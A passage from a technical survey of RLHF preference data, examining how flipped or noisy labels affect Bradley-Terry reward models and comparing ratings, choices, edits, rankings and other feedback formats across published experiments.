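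If a share $p$ of raters truly prefer response A and a share $\varepsilon$ of all choices are flipped, the data will show A winning with a frequency of

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds on this formula. With 20% of choices flipped, a true 90% preference for A appears as 74%, and the Bradley-Terry score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still comes out ahead, as it will at any flip rate below 50% given enough labels. For closely matched responses, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels for the same certainty at a 20% flip rate, and 25 times as many at 40%.

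Wrong labels shrink large reward gaps the most. A 99% preference has a gap of 4.60. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces it to 1.35, and no gap can exceed 1.39 at that flip rate. A dangerous response and a clumsy one therefore end up almost the same distance below a good one. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the rewards, but it does affect PPO, because halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

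Random errors distort ratings less. If raters replace 20% of their scores with a random number from 1 to 5, which averages 3, the average score falls to 4.6 for a response that deserves a 5 and rises to 2.2 for one that deserves a 2. Every gap between average scores shrinks by a fifth, so the gaps keep their relative sizes.

Differences between raters are a bigger problem. In the earlier example about atmospheric gases, the strict rater gave answer A 3 points and answer B 1, while the lenient rater gave them 5 and 4. If the strict rater scores only A and the lenient one only B, the data will show A with 3 and B with 4, which is the wrong order even though neither rater made a mistake. Standardising each rater's scores can fix this if each rater has scored enough answers.

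### What errors do to marks, edits and rankings

Suppose a rater marks answer B's correct list of gases as false, instead of its claim that oxygen makes up 78% of the air. B's total would stay the same, because the sentence-level experiment described earlier added 0.5 for an accurate sentence and subtracted 0.5 for an inaccurate one. The rewards for relevance and completeness wouldn't change either. But training would now discourage the correct list and encourage the false claim.

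A wrong edit can teach an even more specific error. A rater who believes that carbon dioxide is the third most common gas might change "argon" to "carbon dioxide" in answer A. The two versions differ only there, so the preference pair teaches only that mistake. If the rater instead chose a different response over A, the label would still be wrong, but the responses would also differ in length, tone and wording, so the label's effect would be spread across all those features.

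The damage to a ranked list depends on how far a response is out of place. In a list of four, swapping two neighbours reverses one of the six pairs, while putting the worst response first reverses three.

These conclusions about marks and edits are inferred from how the training losses work, because the experiments below corrupt only choices and ratings. The closest evidence comes from *Text2Grad*, where spans that GPT-4o marked without first reasoning led to worse programming results than a single score per response.

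### Experiments that corrupt the labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. RewardBench results followed the same pattern. They call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

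The percentage of its best accuracy that a model keeps overstates its robustness, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it means an accuracy of about 55%, so the model has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95% means an accuracy of 66.5%, a loss of less than a fifth of that advantage.

The flips also moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 50%, as expected from the formula. This can improve calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the average calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.09, probably because the models had been overconfident.

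Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points. Flipping 50%, which leaves no information in the labels, lowered it by 17.4 points. The drop at 30% is about a quarter of the drop at 50%, although Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged at moderate flip rates. The average score gap shrank faster, halving when 16% of labels were flipped. For a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 33%.

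Random errors can also strengthen a systematic bias. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were flipped. As the labels became less informative, the reward model relied more on length.

The original labels contain errors too, so the true error rates in these experiments are higher than the flip rates. If 20% of labels are already wrong, randomly flipping 30% of all labels raises the error rate to 38%.

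Graded comparisons seem to tolerate small labeling errors well. Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted HelpSteer2's preference strengths and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the corrupted labels. Moving every label one grade up or down at random gave a RewardBench score of 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing 25% of labels with random grades lowered the score to 80.4%, and replacing 50% lowered it to 75.7%.

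Small mistakes did little harm partly because a one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Each label was also equally likely to move either way, so the errors mostly cancelled out, although the paper calls them systematic. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if raters consistently exaggerated their preferences.

### Does accuracy reveal the damage to the policy?

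A reward model's accuracy does not reliably indicate how much label errors harm the policy. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO and measured how often its responses beat the starting model's. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat the starting model more often than not.

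Xu and colleagues measured accuracy and win rate on the same DPO-trained models and found that the two can differ sharply. They chose which labels to flip based on features such as response length, so the errors followed a pattern.

| Labels flipped | HH_Golden, accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
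| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 5 points, but the policy went from beating its starting model in most comparisons to losing about two-thirds of them. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% reduced accuracy almost to chance, yet the policy's win rate was nearly as high as with the original labels. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the damage on HH_Golden and overestimated it on UltraFeedback. The policies were small, and another language model judged the responses, so its preferences may explain some of the mismatch between accuracy and win rate.

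A reward model's own scores also don't reliably reveal wrong training labels. Wu used reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the selections with a model trained on the original labels. By that measure, the reward model trained with 50% of labels flipped did no better than random selection, yet its own scores for the selected responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

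The studies disagree about whether errors on close pairs do more harm than random ones. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs were about as harmful as the same number of random flips. But when Wu flipped the closest 30% of pairs, 40% of the reward model's original preferences on test pairs were reversed, compared with 20% after random flips. One likely explanation is that Wu reversed every close pair, which teaches the model the opposite preference. Gao and colleagues instead simulated raters who were unsure about close pairs but still right more often than not, which only weakens the original preference.

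### Is the right order enough?

A reward model may tolerate label errors that mostly shrink the gaps between rewards and leave their order intact. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the model only has to preserve the order of the true rewards. For example, if it scores three responses 1, 4 and 9 when their true rewards are 1, 2 and 3, best-of-n will still pick the right one.

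The argument is weaker when a policy has to trade reward on one prompt against reward on another, the problem that Whitfill and Slocum raised. With these scores, raising one response's true reward from 2 to 3 adds 5 points, while raising another's from 1 to 2 adds 3, though the true gains are equal.

If only the order matters, a simpler loss will do. Sun and colleagues separate each pair and train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response was a winner or a loser. With a neural network, the loss for a pair is

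$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1+e^{-r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

For scores of 1 and 0, this gives 0.313 + 0.693, or about 1.01. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these have a fixed zero, where winning and losing are equally likely.

Sun and colleagues compared the two losses on 40,000 simulated choices, with error rates from 5% to 38%, and used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers did better at higher error rates and lost less performance as errors increased. Gao and colleagues put the share of wrong preferences in human preference datasets at 20% to 40%, which would favor the classifiers. But the reward models Sun and colleagues tested were small networks or decision trees that worked from fixed numerical summaries of the text,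 and the result may not hold when developers train a whole language model as the reward model.

The study also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. These tend to differ more in quality than two responses from a model to the same prompt, which are often similar. If quality is normally distributed and varies as much between prompts as within them, the average gap is 41% wider, so raters should make fewer mistakes.

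In the simulations, comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. It added little when each same-prompt pair contained the best and worst of ten responses. The simulated rater was itself a reward model, so it scored responses to every prompt on a common scale. A human rater would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good program. The reward model may also learn which prompts are easy instead of which responses are good.

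### Repeated labels, filtering and robust losses

Asking several raters is the simplest protection against random slips, but it is expensive. Asking one rater to justify a choice is less reliable than it seems. Wu had 50 crowdworkers choose between responses, then secretly showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. The workers failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps, and in 21% of cases they gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. Raters who could still see both responses might have noticed more often.

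Developers can also drop doubtful pairs. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which a reward model scored one response clearly higher. A cut-off of 80% confidence improved the policy when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. Filtering didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly at random, because clear pairs contained as many errors as close ones. A cut-off of 99% made results worse for every type of error, because too little data remained. These results probably overstate the benefit, because the confidence figures came from the same reward model that defined the correct answers.

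A third option is to keep all the pairs and allow for errors in the loss. Xu and colleagues put the flip formula inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. A $p$ of only 1% suggests that the label is wrong. Under the ordinary loss, this label pulls on the score gap with a strength of 0.99. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, the pull falls to 0.07, so the label has almost no effect. When $p$ is 50%, the pull falls only from 0.50 to 0.40.

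Simpler methods assume that every pair is equally likely to have its label flipped. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), a loss that corrects for this flip rate beat both ordinary DPO and label smoothing, which treats every choice as slightly uncertain. Xu and colleagues instead estimate a separate rate for each pair. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, their method gave Llama 3.1 8B a win rate of 68.5%, compared with about 56% for DPO and for both single-rate methods.

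That advantage may not carry over to naturally occurring errors. The researchers based the flipped labels partly on response length, which their method also used to find them. When they trained a smaller model on the original UltraFeedback labels, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate stayed at about 67%.

For ratings, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares each label with the labels of similar responses and leaves out those that fit worst. If nine similar responses have high scores and a tenth has a low one, training will probably ignore the tenth. To test it, the researchers reduced ratings to two classes, high and low, and flipped some of them. The method had a lower squared error than 15 other noise-robust methods on three datasets, and all 15 beat ordinary training. The gains in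 the policy were smaller. On HarmBench, a safety test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.745 with the new method and 0.727 with ordinary training.

Shared bias is much harder to remove, because biased labels agree with one another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle when errors follow the same patterns as correct labels. Some researchers now test for this. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), for example, flips labels by response length to create a false preference for short responses. If longer responses nearly always win in a real dataset, the labels alone can't show whether raters valued the extra detail or were just impressed by the length. A developer needs other evidence, such as expert judgements or comparisons between responses of equal length.

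### When is disagreement an error?

Methods for finding wrong labels usually flag surprising ones, which may not be mistakes. Pan and colleagues ran a program called Cleanlab on public datasets, and it flagged 3.6% of labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection of preferences between Reddit responses. It is unlikely that nearly half of SHP's labels are mistakes. Cleanlab would also flag many labels in a dataset about matters of taste, because a model can't predict each person's choice. Wu cites research in which more than 30% of examples showed disagreement with systematic causes.

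The main objection to filtering is that dropping disputed pairs removes the hard cases, where a reward model most needs guidance, along with the views of people who disagree with the majority. Removing outliers has a similar effect. If one rater in five notices that a response recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, that rater's label will look like the error. HelpSteer2-Preference kept only the three most similar labels, so its cleaning would have discarded that one. Robust losses can also suppress such labels, and a developer is less likely to notice because the labels stay in the dataset.

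Asking the same rater again can help separate slips from differences of opinion. Someone who clicked the wrong button will usually correct the choice, while someone with a minority view will probably repeat it. Repeating every comparison in a dataset is expensive, but a developer could repeat only the disputed ones and have an expert check those that involve facts.

When raters disagree about taste, developers can keep every vote instead of recording only the winner. If three of five raters prefer A, training on all five votes gives a score gap of about 0.41, whereas recording only that A won would make the preference look unanimous. But best-of-n will still pick A every time, so keeping the votes doesn't guarantee that the minority gets the kind of response it wants. To serve both groups, developers also have to record who preferred which response and train the policy to adapt to the user.

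## Which format trains the best reward model from the same responses?

Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons of the same responses have been about equally accurate, and training on both may be slightly better than training on either alone. Lambert calls the choice between them the largest decision in collecting preference data, and says that developers usually train on comparisons and keep any ratings as extra information. No published study appears to have tested other formats in a comparable way, by having people label the same responses with spans, edits and ranked lists in equal amounts of time.

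### What a fair comparison needs

Formats have to be compared on the same prompts and responses, because differences between datasets can be far larger than differences between formats. HelpSteer2-Preference reports that reward models built on Llama 3 70B scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions when trained on any of three older datasets, and above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2. Two of the older datasets contain ratings, as HelpSteer2 does, so the format can't explain the gap.

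Raters also have to label in the format being tested. Developers often convert ratings into pairs, but Bradley-Terry models trained on such pairs did comparatively poorly in early experiments by Wang and colleagues.

Rater time should also be equal across formats. If correcting a response takes five times as long as marking it, 100 corrections should be compared with 500 marks.

Finally, the evaluation shouldn't favor one of the formats. Whitfill and Slocum report that a model trained on stated payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. A model can therefore learn something from the payments, but this test favors the model trained to predict them.

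A benchmark can also favor one source of labels. People labelled some of RewardBench's difficult chat questions, and GPT-4 labelled the rest. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with one from Skywork that was trained partly on GPT-4's judgements. Their model scored within about two points of Skywork's on the questions people had labelled, but 11 to 19 points lower on those GPT-4 had labelled.

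### Ratings and choices from the same raters

HelpSteer2-Preference comes closest to a fair comparison because the same raters supplied both ratings and choices. Wang and colleagues trained every reward model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested each one on RewardBench.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
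| Choices, plain Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Choices and strength, margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Choices and strength, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression first, then the scaled loss | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Extrapolation moves the model's weights further in the direction they changed between the regression stage and the scaled stage, without using new labels.

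Reward models trained on ratings scored 1.5 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on plain choices. Adding preference strength closed most of that gap, but only with the scaled loss, which gives strong preferences more weight. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Ratings did at least as well as comparisons even though RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, which is what comparisons train it to do.

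The ranking of formats varied by category. The model trained on plain choices had the best reasoning score of any single-format model and the worst safety score. Adding a margin left the overall score unchanged but raised safety by 4.1 points and lowered reasoning by 3.1.

The comparison didn't give the two formats equal data, computing or rater time. HelpSteer2 has ratings for about 10,000 prompts, but cleaning left only 6,766 preference pairs for training. The regression models also went through their data twice, while the Bradley-Terry models went through theirs once because a second pass made them overfit. As a result, regression took about three times as much computing. Raters made each choice just after scoring both responses on five qualities, so the data can't show how long a choice alone would take.

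### Are the gaps larger than the noise?

Most of the gaps in the table are too small to rank the formats with confidence. A score of 93% on RewardBench's 2,985 prompts has a margin of error of about one point, although the margin for differences between models is narrower because they were all tested on the same prompts. The 0.3-point gap between ratings and the scaled loss is very weak evidence that either is better.

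Wang and colleagues' method of selecting scores adds to the uncertainty. For each method, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model, and reported the highest RewardBench score. This raises every score somewhat, most of all where results vary most between versions. They also tried nearly 30 step sizes for the extrapolation, which gained 0.4 points.

Data cleaning made about as much difference as the format. When the researchers kept the pairs on which raters disagreed widely, the score of 93.7 fell to 92.7. When they also used every rater's label instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3, a total drop of 1.4 points. The gap between ratings and plain choices was almost the same size.

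The base model can matter more than either. Two of Skywork's second-generation reward models have 8 billion parameters each. In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 84.1 and the one built on Qwen3 scored 78.4.

Repeated training runs give a better idea of the noise. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues trained each version of their reward model 30 times, each time on a different split of the MultiPref data. Using stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points (p = 0.41). If they used a standard test, that implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, so even with 30 runs a gain would have to reach roughly 1.5 points to be significant. The HelpSteer2 table gives one score per method. Its models are larger and its benchmark is easier, so the noise may be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

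Kaufmann and colleagues also trained one version with random values in place of preference strength, a control that other studies of formats should copy. This version still beat the standard Bradley-Terry model on held-out MultiPref pairs, so a new loss can raise accuracy even when the extra labels contain no information. The advantage disappeared on RewardBench 2, where only informative labels helped.

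Training length could also change which format seems better. The plain Bradley-Terry model did better on MultiPref after two passes through the data, but better on RewardBench 2 after three.

Agreement between raters was the most useful sign of preference strength in that study. Training on it matched the plain model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four labels, so 70 pairs used 280 labels. The study didn't test labeling 280 different pairs once each, which would take the same rater time.

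### Why might two formats beat one?

A control experiment by Wang and colleagues provides the best evidence that ratings and preferences complement each other. They took the regression model, which scored 93.0, and continued training it with the scaled loss. The model reached 92.9 when the training pairs were made from the same ratings and 93.7 when they used the raters' actual preferences. The second stage therefore helped only when it added new labels.

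One explanation is that, as suggested earlier, preferences capture differences too small for a five-point scale, which pairs made from ratings leave out.

But the gain could come from having two noisy measurements instead of one, which helps even when both measure the same thing. A second round of ratings might have helped just as much, but the study didn't include one.

The gain also depended on the loss function and the order of training. Training the regression model further with the plain loss gave 92.7, and with the margin loss 93.0, so neither improved on ratings alone. Training with Bradley-Terry first and regression second gave 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the wide range of Bradley-Terry scores, which regression then had to fit into the rating scale.

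After submitting the paper, the researchers learned that 42 of their prompts shared a phrase of at least seven words with RewardBench. Without those prompts, the two-stage model scored 93.3. The change is small, as they say, but the model's advantage over ratings alone was only 0.7 points to begin with.

### Which labels trained the better policy?

Real preferences produced better policies than converted ratings, while the different ways of using preference strength made no visible difference. The table shows results for policies that Wang and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

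| Training method | Labels | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO | Ratings converted into pairs | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| DPO | Choices, plain loss | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO | Choices and strength, margin loss | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO | Choices and strength, scaled loss | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | Best reward model (94.1) | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | Best reward model (94.1) | 57.6 | 85.0 |

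With the plain DPO loss, models trained on choices scored 7.8 points higher on AlpacaEval and 5.1 points higher on Arena-Hard than models trained on ratings converted to pairs, and both differences exceed the margins of error. These results are a good reason to collect choices if the training method needs pairs. But they are not a fair test of ratings, because the conversion discards ties and the plain loss ignores how far apart two scores are.

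The three DPO policies trained on real preferences are too close to separate, and on Arena-Hard all three scored below the untrained model.

The algorithm mattered far more than the labels. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, scored 26 points higher than PPO on Arena-Hard with the same reward model, although GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and REINFORCE's responses were about a fifth longer. This version of REINFORCE samples four responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three.

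Wang and colleagues used only their best reward model for this reinforcement learning. They didn't train separate policies with the ratings model and the scaled model, so their results don't show whether these two models, which nearly tied on RewardBench, would produce similarly good policies.

PPO with an older reward model trained only on ratings produced a policy that scored 49.3 on Arena-Hard. That reward model had a different base model and a much lower RewardBench score (88.8), so the rating format may have had little effect on the policy's score.

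Whitfill and Slocum came nearer to equal rater time with payments and choices, but as noted earlier, both of their policies were weak.

### Does higher accuracy mean a better policy?

A small gain in benchmark accuracy is weak evidence that a reward model will train a better policy. In the PPO experiments described earlier, Malik and colleagues found little difference between policies trained with reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores spanned almost 19 points. The starting policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests, and most trained policies came close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. Even the 3.0-point gain from rater agreement looks small compared with that range of RewardBench 2 scores.

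The nine tests in that comparison mostly measure knowledge and skills with definite answers, so they might miss an improvement in tone or judgement that people would notice. The comparison also covers only policies that started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

Accuracy depends on which pairs a benchmark contains. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $D$ is the collection of pairs, then

$$\text{accuracy} = P_{(x,y,y')\sim D}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

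During RLHF, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on other prompts and other models' responses can therefore be misleading. The responses in RewardBench 2 come from 20 models and some human writers. A reward model could do well on that mixture and still be poor at distinguishing between two similar responses from one policy.

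Experiments by Malik and colleagues support this concern. Performance fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used for PPO, though the mismatch in base models noted earlier reduced it more. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n performance well and PPO performance poorly. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the published model directly.

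Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Malik and colleagues cite evidence that a reward model's usefulness depends partly on how widely its scores vary across a policy's responses to a prompt. Suppose one reward model scores three responses 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the responses correctly, but under the same drift penalty, training with the second would barely change the policy.

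This matters for comparing formats because reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons produce scores on very different scales. A developer can rescale all the scores at once, but that won't help if a reward model gives responses very different scores on some prompts and nearly the same scores on others.

Accuracy can also hide a failure as serious as the policy collapse in the R-Align experiments.

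### Six kinds of simulated feedback

The widest direct comparison of formats, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), uses simulated robots and cars instead of language. It tests six kinds of feedback on ten control tasks: six in which a simulated body learns to move, one with a robot arm and three with driving.

The researchers recorded segments of up to 50 steps from agents at different stages of training, then calculated feedback labels from the task's true reward or from the behaviour of strong agents, rather than collecting them from people.

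| Feedback | How the researchers simulated it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A segment's total reward, sorted into ten bands | Regression |
| Comparison | Which of two segments earned more | Bradley-Terry |
| Demonstration | A strong agent's segment, preferred to random behaviour | Bradley-Terry |
| Correction | A strong agent's segment from the same starting point, preferred to the original | Bradley-Terry |
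| Description | The average reward for a cluster of similar steps | Regression |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two clusters has the higher average | Bradley-Terry |

Metz and colleagues found that descriptions and descriptive preferences generally trained the best agents, though demonstrations worked better on a swimming task. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks, and they see this as a challenge to the idea that comparisons are the best format. On three tasks, some kinds of feedback trained agents as good as the experts. On others, including the swimming task, agents did much worse than those trained with the true reward.

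Descriptions had a large advantage, however. The researchers grouped up to 500,000 steps into 10,000 clusters, so each description averaged about 50 exact rewards, while each comparison provided at most one bit. Descriptions also applied to single steps, which removed the credit assignment problem. The test gave each format a similar number of labels, but no person could supply descriptions that precise in the time it takes to make a comparison.

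Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the rewards behind the labels. The errors affected reward models trained on descriptions least, while those trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents, especially when the feedback consisted of corrections. The researchers suggest that the errors mostly affected near-identical pairs and so made training concentrate on clearer ones.

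With fewer labels, performance fell less for comparisons than for ratings and descriptions. This result is less certain because the researchers had calculated the rating bands and clusters from the full dataset.

Combining formats had mixed results. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single format on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the single formats did on average. In a preliminary test on a running task, every pair of formats that excluded corrections outperformed either format alone. Adding a weak format can therefore cancel the benefit of combining good ones.

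In these experiments, a reward model's quality was also only weakly linked to the performance of the agent trained with it. On a task with a humanoid body, agents came close to expert performance even though their reward models correlated poorly with the true reward. On a task with a four-legged body, the correlation was high, but the agents still performed well below expert level.

Simulated control tasks can show whether a training method can use a format and how much it could learn from accurate labels, but not how accurately or quickly people would produce those labels. The simulated formats also differ from their counterparts in language. A simulated correction replaces a whole segment with an expert's behaviour, while a rater can correct the false statement about oxygen in answer B by changing one word. A description has no standard equivalent for text, though a rubric rule that applies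 to many responses comes close. Metz and colleagues leave language models and real human feedback to future work.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a platform for five kinds of feedback, including comparisons, ratings and boxes drawn around important objects, and had crowdworkers label 30 control tasks. But Metz and colleagues point out that the project collected datasets for only two of the five kinds, so it can't show which works best.

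### Comparisons nobody has run

A few studies come close to testing richer formats at equal rater time. In the study by Wu, Hu and colleagues, marks and comparisons each took about six minutes per question, but they trained three reward models on the marks and only one on the comparisons. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler compared marks with corrections at roughly equal effort, but they trained a translation system directly, without a reward model.

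At the speeds measured in CH-Wang's study, an equal-time test of 100 hours per format might compare about 860 pairs in which raters only chose a response with about 790 in which they also marked passages. The marks seem likely to make up for the 8% reduction in pairs, given how well the rewritten responses worked as training data. Nobody has timed edits or rankings on the same material, so a developer would have to time them before including them in the test.

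Ranked lists may be the most promising format to test. By the calculation given earlier, a ranking of four equally good responses is worth about 3.8 separate comparisons. A rater would have to read 7.6 responses to make those comparisons, but only four to make the ranking. If reading takes most of the time, ranking should be more efficient, unless people rank much more carelessly than they compare.

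A full test would have to train several policies for each format and ask people to judge the results. Measuring a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons. Six formats make 15 pairs, which would require 36,000 comparisons. At 79 seconds per comparison and $12 an hour, as in the study by Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, this would take about 790 hours and cost roughly $9,500, not including the cost of collecting the training labels.
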